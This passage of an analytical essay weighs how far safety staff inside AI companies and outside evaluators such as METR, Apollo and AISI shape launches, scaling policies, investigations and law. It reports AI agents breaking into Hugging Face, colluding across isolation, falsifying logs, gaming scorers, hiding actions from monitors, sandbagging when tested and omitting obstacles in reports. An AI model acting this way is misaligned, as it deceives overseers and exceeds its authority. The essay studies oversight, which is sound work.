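The staff's role in this is somewhat clearer than in the letter. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI abandoned the launch after researchers flagged the behaviour. Without their tests, executives might not have known that the new model was worse. The press accounts don't report who argued for shelving it or whether anyone objected, so the safety staff may have had to persuade reluctant executives, or the executives may have agreed as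 soon as they read the results.

The executives had several other reasons to agree. Since July, OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face and gained access to an Australian health database. On 20 September another OpenAI model, in training and supposedly offline, found a way to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and other work with its most capable models. A few days after that, it would have been very hard to defend releasing a model known to exceed its authority.

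OpenAI had also just launched GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, describing it in *GPT-6 Astra* as its most aligned model yet. It had built a new test, based partly on the Hugging Face break-in, of whether a model would go beyond its intended scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 48% of cases when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A successor that overstepped more often would have undermined OpenAI's claim within weeks. Business customers also have a commercial reason to avoid a model that misreports its own work.

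OpenAI gave up less than the word "shelved" suggests. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a list of its safety reports on released models, includes another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. GPT-6.1 would have come out sometime in October, two to seven weeks earlier. By the time it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

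It is less clear that the replacement, GPT-6.2, met a higher standard. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of poor reporting. Since the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 could still be an improvement on GPT-6.1. But OpenAI was evidently willing to release a model that reported less fully than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect.

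The decision also lends some support to the case Altman and Brockman made in 2024 for more testing of models in development, because such tests gave OpenAI a reason to stop a release. But they don't replace the Superalignment team's intended work on systems that people may be unable to test reliably.

### When staff get their way

The four disputes differ in several respects at once, which makes it hard to say what decided them.

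| What staff wanted | Who supported it | Outside pressure | Cost to the company | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A charter clause on helping safer rivals, 2019 | Amodei, with Altman's agreement | Little | Possibly the terms of Microsoft's investment | Microsoft gained the power to block mergers |
| Computing power for Superalignment, 2023–24 | A team of about 25, with a cofounder until November 2023 | Little before the resignations | Up to a fifth of the 2023 total | The team got far less than promised |
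| Government help to pace AI development, July 2026 | Over 1,100 employees, including executives | Strong after the Hugging Face break-in | Almost none at first | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request |
| A safe enough GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Safety testers, and executives by the end | Very strong after further incidents | A delay of some weeks | OpenAI shelved the model |

The number of staff seems to matter least. Twenty-five specialists couldn't get the computing power they had been publicly promised, while a test result from what may have been a small group helped to stop a launch. The letter had far more supporters than either group, but executives signed it too, so it isn't evidence of what 1,100 ordinary employees could achieve against their leaders' wishes. The 2023 employee revolt that brought Altman back as chief executive suggests that a large part of the workforce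 can force a decision, but there is no comparable case of a workforce insisting on a costly safety measure.

Backing from leadership seems necessary for anything expensive, but it is not enough. The Superalignment team struggled more after Sutskever lost his standing. Amodei had the chief executive's agreement in 2019 and still didn't get what he asked for, because Microsoft wanted something else. Promises also seem more useful when staff can check whether the company has kept them. Nobody could say exactly how much computing power the Superalignment team should have received in a given year, but staff could check that GPT-6.1 Astra had scored worse than its predecessor on particular tests.

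The effects of cost and outside pressure are harder to separate, because the disputes staff won were both less expensive for the company and fought under stronger outside pressure than the ones they lost. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in 2024 helps a little. Staff had only nine days to test the model's safety, according to sources cited by Fortune. A few more weeks of testing would have meant a delay similar to the one OpenAI accepted in 2026, but the launch went ahead, which suggests that outside pressure made a difference. The comparison is imperfect, because the 2026 tests found a serious problem and the sources don't say that the GPT-4o tests did.

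All of these cases became public because the dispute or the decision was unusually large. A manager who quietly agrees or refuses to delay a risky feature for a week doesn't make the news. The cases therefore can't show how often safety staff succeed, and they would leave out most of the influence that Nanda describes.

The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario could run cheap tests and keep the results ready, and even a careless company might act on them after a serious incident. The employees would have much less chance of persuading the company to adopt an expensive measure before one. If the first serious incident is also the catastrophe, acting on the results afterward will be too late.

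## How much outsiders can change what companies and governments do

To hold up a launch, people outside a frontier company have to persuade someone with the power to act, such as the company's leaders, a government, a court or a legislature, whereas an employee can show their manager a bad test result. Sceptics doubt that evaluators such as METR have had more than a nominal effect this way. They think a safety researcher at OpenAI at least has a voice there, while most officials have never heard of small organisations like the evaluators. Defenders of outside work reply that METR has already changed how the large companies behave, and that the head of an agency regulating those companies could shape their policies more directly than a mid-level executive at any of them.

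### An idea that companies adopted

The responsible scaling policy is probably the most successful idea that outsiders have helped bring into the companies. METR, then called ARC Evals, described how such a policy should work in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It wanted each policy to cover which abilities would make a model too dangerous for the company's current safeguards, what safeguards each ability would require, which tests would catch early signs of those abilities, the company's readiness to pause, and how outsiders could check that the company kept its commitments.

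Suppose tests show that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Under METR's proposal, the company would have to make sure that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the model's weights. If it couldn't block the help, it wouldn't release the model or even let its own staff use it. If it couldn't protect the weights, it would stop developing further models with this ability until its security was good enough.

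METR thought that people who feared AI and people who found the fear premature could both accept this kind of policy, because a company would have to stop only if its tests found something dangerous. It hoped several companies would adopt such policies within months.

Anthropic's first policy is dated 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its proposal. METR had already been consulting several parties about the idea. It credited Paul Christiano with much of the design, and Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on the framing. It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's policy came from these conversations, and Anthropic's 2026 account of the policy's purpose doesn't mention METR. But the two documents are so similar, and appeared so close together, that METR very probably had a real influence on the policy.

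OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic with similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks in their own rules, which require developers of the most capable models to publish how they will assess and manage catastrophic risks.

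The policy's requirements also led Anthropic to develop classifiers that screen both requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, the company put the full set of stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, into use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in praising its own policy, but it makes this claim in the same post where it explains what went wrong, and some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers.

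The promise to pause was the part that didn't last. The exception for what rivals might do was there from the start, though many people had overlooked it, and it later became broader.

| Date | Document | When the company could go ahead without the planned safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
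| September 2023 | METR's proposal | If rivals' progress was unacceptably dangerous and the company had tried everything else, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's second version | If a rival had passed the same danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's third version | No general promise to pause, and stronger safeguards only if rivals adopt them or Anthropic has a clear lead |

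Anthropic was at first stricter than METR on this point. It loosened the exception 16 months before it dropped the pledge, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the rewrite. The danger thresholds were much vaguer in practice than on paper. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and rivals to act, but it could hardly do so when it wasn't sure whether it had reached one.

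Anthropic also found that no single company could put some of the later safeguards in place. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that protecting a model's weights against the most capable states is currently impossible and would probably need help from national security agencies. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive gives the simpler reason that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

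Another weakness of the old policy was that it gave Anthropic a strong reason to decide that a model hadn't quite reached the threshold for pausing. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite, but this weakness helped to change their minds. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause, and they concluded that an honest statement of its limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, Anthropic would have had to either pause, which would have shown governments that it was serious, or break its word, which would have caused a scandal. Now it can publish a report that calls the risk too high and then justifies going ahead, which will have neither effect.

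In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models. These reports can cover models that only its own staff use. The company has kept its existing safeguards and promises to make a serious effort to match any rival that has better ones at a similar cost. Williams and Freund describe it as "grading its own homework", except when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a lot from the public version of the risk report. In that case, an outside reviewer has to check the report.

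The rewrite also raised a threshold that matters a great deal to people worried about self-improving AI. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Even if a model reaches it, the written argument is only something Anthropic recommends to the whole industry.

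METR could not prevent any of this. It had helped to supply the idea, but Anthropic's leaders decided what the idea would commit them to. Karnofsky, one of the idea's founders, led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee and argued that the pledge was unsustainable under competition, so having him on the staff did not preserve it. His career could still be taken as an argument for working inside, since people there decide what a promise means.

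In October 2023, METR added a warning to its proposal that voluntary promises would be insufficient and that it didn't intend them as a substitute for regulation. Some places now require by law that a framework be published, so Anthropic would still have to publish one there even if it no longer wanted to, but none of these laws stopped the company from dropping its pledge to pause.

### Findings that governments use

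AISI, the British institute, can influence policy without waiting for a company to adopt anything. One example is Irving's early work on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, in which companies promised, among other things, to say in advance which risks they would consider intolerable. Anthropic's later trouble with its thresholds shows why the wording matters. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, nobody can tell whether the company has kept its promise.

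Irving doesn't name any wording he changed, so his effect on the commitments could have been anything from a few corrections to a more useful definition of danger. But somebody drafting an international agreement wanted a technical researcher's opinion and got it in time to use it, which is the kind of influence that sceptics say outsiders don't have.

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives a more recent example. The institute evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and he says the results were widely picked up in the British government, other governments and the research community. This is good evidence that officials noticed, but Irving doesn't mention a decision that they made differently, so a sceptic could believe his account and still suspect that ministers read the results and did nothing. He says the institute's private advice has an effect too. He was in a position to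 know, but nobody outside can check.

The way the institute's own government treats it is slightly better evidence. According to Irving, officials have gradually given the institute more freedom to do things differently because it produced results when they did so. A government is unlikely to keep giving the institute more freedom and funding if it never uses the institute's advice. This suggests that the institute has some influence but doesn't show how much.

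AISI's influence probably also depends on which danger it is studying. Companies broadly agree on how a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and they have safeguards against it. AISI can therefore attack a safeguard, and if the attack works, the company has something to fix. People disagree much more about whether AI systems will escape human control, so researchers who run experiments on that danger often have to start by persuading their audience that it exists. Officials who want proof before they act will get it last for risks that haven't appeared yet.

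Private evaluators have less money and no government behind them. One told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that to test responsibly whether a model can exploit serious unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. When he raised this with a frontier company, it told him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

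Evaluators can still produce findings that a company takes seriously. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and published what it describes as the first evidence that frontier models can scheme, meaning secretly pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* mentions press coverage and an entry in the Congressional record, neither of which made any model safer. It also says that OpenAI worked with Apollo the following year on ways to reduce scheming in its models. That partnership is better evidence of influence, because OpenAI committed time and access to work on a problem that Apollo had publicised. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have studied the problem anyway.

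Most of this testing takes place shortly before a release, which may be too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, told Axios in July 2026. The break-in involving OpenAI's models was a recent example. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to a research model that only the company itself used. Testing before public release couldn't have caught the problem, because there was no public release.

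### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

After the break-in, OpenAI let in three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They describe their terms and findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR and Redwood both published on 26 August.

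The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their job was to work out how the agents had behaved, reasoned and cooperated between 26 June and 13 July, dates that OpenAI chose. Their job didn't include examining earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for its analysis.

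OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. The transcripts were extremely long, and each investigator would have had to read about 70 a day to cover them all during the six days on site. The investigators therefore left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also warn that the data omitted a small part of the relevant activity.

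The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible test tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. The investigators think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal the answers. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record of what they did, which is worrying because companies depend on such records to supervise their models.

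Without the investigation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of all this. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI published its own report the same day. The investigators hadn't seen that report and had no mandate to check it, but their work had partly informed it. The investigators also got more access than OpenAI first offered. The original plan was a single two-day visit, but OpenAI invited them back after they questioned how it had put the data together. When they pointed out gaps, it invited them again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts.

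In this case, the investigation therefore changed what the world knows, contrary to the sceptic's view. It is harder to show that it changed what OpenAI did, because the company's staff were already investigating and its plans for preventing another break-in were outside the investigation's mandate.

The terms also gave OpenAI a good deal of control over the published text. It could remove anything that wasn't already public, except a general description of the arrangement. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had more than 100. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their wording and redactions. This shows that an evaluator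 that depends on invitations can become cautious even when nobody asks it to.

One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for this. The commenter wanted AI companies to give a neutral body the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. If companies wouldn't agree, the commenter thought the law should require it after serious incidents.

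METR has asked for something similar. The August investigation established what the agents did but revealed little about why OpenAI's training had produced agents that would do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access that METR thinks investigators would need to find out. They would have to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour, see complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar episodes. For the most thorough answer, researchers would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. Only the company can carry out or pay for that last step, so an outsider would need both permission and a large amount of computing power.

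The precedent has already led to more work of this kind. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that by October METR was investigating incidents at Anthropic too, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to admit embedded evaluators. Those arrangements are also voluntary.

### From testimony to law

The investigators' findings soon reached Congress. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) reported that Cotra would brief senators of both parties on 16 September. Two weeks later, a Senate subcommittee held a public hearing on "rogue AI". Hobbhahn and Chris Painter, now METR's president, were among the witnesses. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Sam Altman declined an invitation.

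In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) argues that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than researchers are learning to control them. He notes that Claude made the code for training a small model three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. He also warns that the tools for detecting scheming are getting less reliable, and proposes four steps for Congress to take before models learn to hide their deception. The speed-up supports his claim about capability but not his claim about control, for which the break-in, with its falsified records, is better evidence.

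Painter made the more limited request that the companies and the federal government tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well the safeguards work, and when agents misbehave. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that several senators supported him. But Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, was more interested in making AI companies pay for the damage their products cause, and the senators didn't agree on what to do next.

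Disclosure and audits might reveal a danger before anybody is hurt. Liability applies after the harm is done, although the prospect of paying damages may make a company more careful beforehand. It would be of little use in the worst case, since nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Evaluators can get a problem onto a committee's agenda, but they can't decide what the committee does about it.

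Outsiders can also sue. The day before the hearing, the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It wants the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other organisations' systems without permission, and isn't asking for money. Liu reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the group won, OpenAI would be under a court order, which it couldn't rewrite the way Anthropic rewrote its policy.

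State legislators have made more progress on audits than Congress has. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a frontier safety bill that provides for annual audits, and California now has a law on standards for auditors.

The main federal proposals come from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, who released a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* explains that federally licensed auditors would have looked for safety incidents at the companies, which would have faced a $1 million penalty for each violation. Industry critics complained of an "aggressive auditing regime". The draft would also have restricted state rules for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override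 three state laws on frontier developers.

A month later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish reports on it and disclose serious incidents. Larger developers would have further duties, and the government would gain emergency powers. Independent auditors would need accreditation from the Department of Commerce, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026).

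The sponsors introduced the bill within days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, but the June draft already contained audits and incident reports. In 2023, METR had named third-party audits and regulation as the next steps after voluntary policies, and Brundage's institute had published its plan for audits in January 2026. The break-in probably brought the bill attention that it wouldn't have had otherwise, while years of outside work had produced proposals the bill could draw on. It is unclear how much of the text any one group is responsible for. Evaluators also stand to benefit, since a law that requires audits creates work for auditors.

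The bill could also undo some of what campaigners have won in the states. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, promises a single national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk. The bill would override less state law than the June draft, and states could still regulate how people use AI. But it would take over audits, so Illinois might have to give up its own audit rules. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the federal audits happen and how strict they are.

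The sceptic has the strongest case so far on this route. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. At the end of that month, the companies' promise to the White House to use outside auditors was still "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out at the hearing that they could stop treating it as binding.

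## What each side can see

Evaluators can warn a company or a senator about a danger only if they know about it. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI and the transcripts the company gave them, while an OpenAI employee could have kept looking for months. This greater access has long been one of the best reasons to work inside a company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some outsiders in, though on very different terms.

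How much access researchers need depends on what they want to find out. They can answer some questions with the public product alone, but others require access to a model before its release, its inner workings, its training records, or the company's documents and staff.

### Testing a finished model

Anyone with an account can test a public product. This is enough to find out whether users can trick a model into giving dangerous help, or whether a flaw the company says it has fixed is still there. Evaluators don't need permission either. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past evaluations, including several of the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR studied with no company involvement.

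But by then the model is already in use, and a tester often can't tell which part of the product produced a result. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas, the model itself may have refused, or a separate filter may have caught the request. The difference matters because a thief who copied the model's weights would get the model without the filter.

Companies also let some outsiders test models before release. OpenAI says that since GPT-4 it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development. For GPT-5, the outside tests covered how long the model could work alone, whether it schemed or evaded oversight, whether it could plan laboratory work, and how well it could attack computers. An evaluator who finds a problem at this stage can report it while the company still has time to fix it or delay the launch.

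Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) extends Hobbhahn's point that tests just before a release may come too late. A model used only inside the company could already tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs, which no test of the model can reveal.

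Apollo's remaining objection is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes models that then do worse on purpose in tests of dangerous abilities, or act more cooperatively than they otherwise would. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes for real. It would misbehave about once in 1,000 tests, but about ten times in 1,000 real situations. The tests would therefore understate the danger tenfold, and running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

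### Looking inside the model

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for giving auditors more access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a model requests and read its answers. White-box access adds the weights and the computations inside the model. The paper argues that white-box access allows stronger attacks, better explanations of the model's behaviour, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples.

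An attacker with white-box access can calculate which small changes to a request would make a forbidden answer more likely, and so can find weaknesses much faster than one with black-box access, who has to try one wording after another. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which shows what the model could do for someone who stole it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a forum post, quotes an early statement that METR would have to fine-tune the final version of GPT-4 before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

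White-box access may also help with models that recognise tests, which Apollo Research (2026) gives as a reason outside evaluators need it. An evaluator could find the internal signals that appear when a model suspects it is being tested, weaken them, and run the test again. Anthropic used a similar method to make Claude constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge, but it strengthened a signal instead of weakening one. If the model now behaves worse, its earlier good results partly depended on noticing the test. If nothing changes, the evaluator may have found the wrong signals, so a good result is only moderately reassuring.

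Companies have reason to be careful with this access because it could expose the weights to theft. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for going beyond black-box methods but spend much of their paper on how to do so securely when the evaluator works remotely. Evaluators also need to keep some test questions private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Position*. If a company learned the questions and they ended up in its training data, the next model could pass without being any safer.

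### The record of training

Tests of a finished model may show that it misbehaves but reveal little about why. Researchers with a series of checkpoints saved during training can run the same test on each one. If a behaviour appears between two checkpoints, they can look at what the training rewarded in that interval.

OpenAI and Apollo have already found problems this way. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work showing that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour whatever the grader seems to want over what the user asked for. The final model alone couldn't have shown that trend. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also discovered that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions telling its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users.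 An outsider who saw only the released model might never have found those instructions.

Training data can also show whether a good test result is reliable. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that has studied whether models resist being shut down, says that when a model does well on a test of shutdown resistance, only someone with the training data can tell whether the company trained it to do well on that test. A model trained that way might still resist shutdown in a situation that looked different.

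### Documents and staff

Casper, Ezell and colleagues also wanted auditors to see information about how a company develops and uses its models, including its own test results. Without it, an evaluator can't check the company's reasoning, which can be weak even if the model passes every test. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought that Anthropic's argument overlooked one way in which AI research could speed up substantially.

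This kind of review has become more ambitious. In its pilot review for Anthropic, METR (2025) used evidence such as capability tests, an alignment audit and the behaviour of models already in use. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI internally. The companies then decided which of their private information METR could publish.

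Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely: training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests find no tendency to do so, the model never tried to during internal use, and monitoring would catch the relevant reasoning. Evaluators need training records to check the first claim, the model itself to run the tests, logs of internal use to look for attempts, and both the monitors and the model's reasoning to check the last claim.

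One example would disprove the claim that a model never tried to subvert its developers during internal use. Confirming the claim is much harder, because an evaluator who finds nothing in 5% of the logs has learned little about whether a rare behaviour appears in the rest. Evaluators with partial access are therefore better at catching a company in a mistake than at certifying that it is safe.

Staff can help evaluators work out what to ask for, which documents can't do. A new evaluator may not realise that a certain log exists, or that everyone at the company distrusts a certain test. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, says that internal teams have deep knowledge of their own systems. It has an interest in saying so, but Apollo Research agrees that developers understand their training runs much better than outsiders feasibly could.

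### What employees don't see

Employees also see only part of what their company does. Even OpenAI's Superalignment team never learned exactly how much computing power the company had promised it. Someone who joins a frontier company to work on interpretability may not see how it decides on releases.

Outsiders also know some things that employees don't. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors can be especially useful in specialised or classified areas, where a company may lack the necessary data or expertise. Evaluators can also work with competing companies. METR works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. An employee of one of these companies who wanted to compare how well all four monitor their models would usually have to rely on what the other three publish.

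### The pledges and the Anthropic agreement

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess finished models and how the company trains them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes the proposal, in which Amodei also committed Anthropic to providing this access whatever other companies did. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

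The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Information a company regards as valuable intellectual property can also be relevant to the risk, so both sides can have good reasons for their positions. A source told Reuters that Anthropic later became more flexible.

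On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR this access. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space, and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

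Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed. This protects METR if a company uses confidentiality to hide embarrassing information. Readers would at least learn that METR objected, though they couldn't judge the dispute for themselves.

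NDTV reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Excluding the architecture could matter because many safety plans depend on reading a model's written reasoning, which would be less useful if a new design let the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR could probably notice some of the effects in the model's behaviour, but would be slower to understand the cause.

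METR is the only evaluator in the top of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to similar redactions, and will get more information than those in the lowest tier. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations. One of them, SecureBio, has published a pilot review of one risk report and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

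### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August 2026, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could see code and documents and talk to some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions.

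On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says it gives assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. The four agreements differ a good deal from one another and from Anthropic's agreement with METR.

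| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and incidents | Six people, with access close to that of risk staff; no company veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they talk to and can redact evidence |
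| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and whether its monitors work | METR sets its own priorities for the run, within the access OpenAI agrees to |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether the alignment tests after training are good enough | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish findings |

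In 2027, Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). If the study goes ahead, it could reveal what outsiders currently have to guess from press reports, such as who argued for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, and Mowshowitz (2026) describes it that way in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

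Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. OpenAI will supply relevant code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, and will let Apollo query intermediate checkpoints. The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what the training rewards and one on tests, internal use and detection. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't answer.

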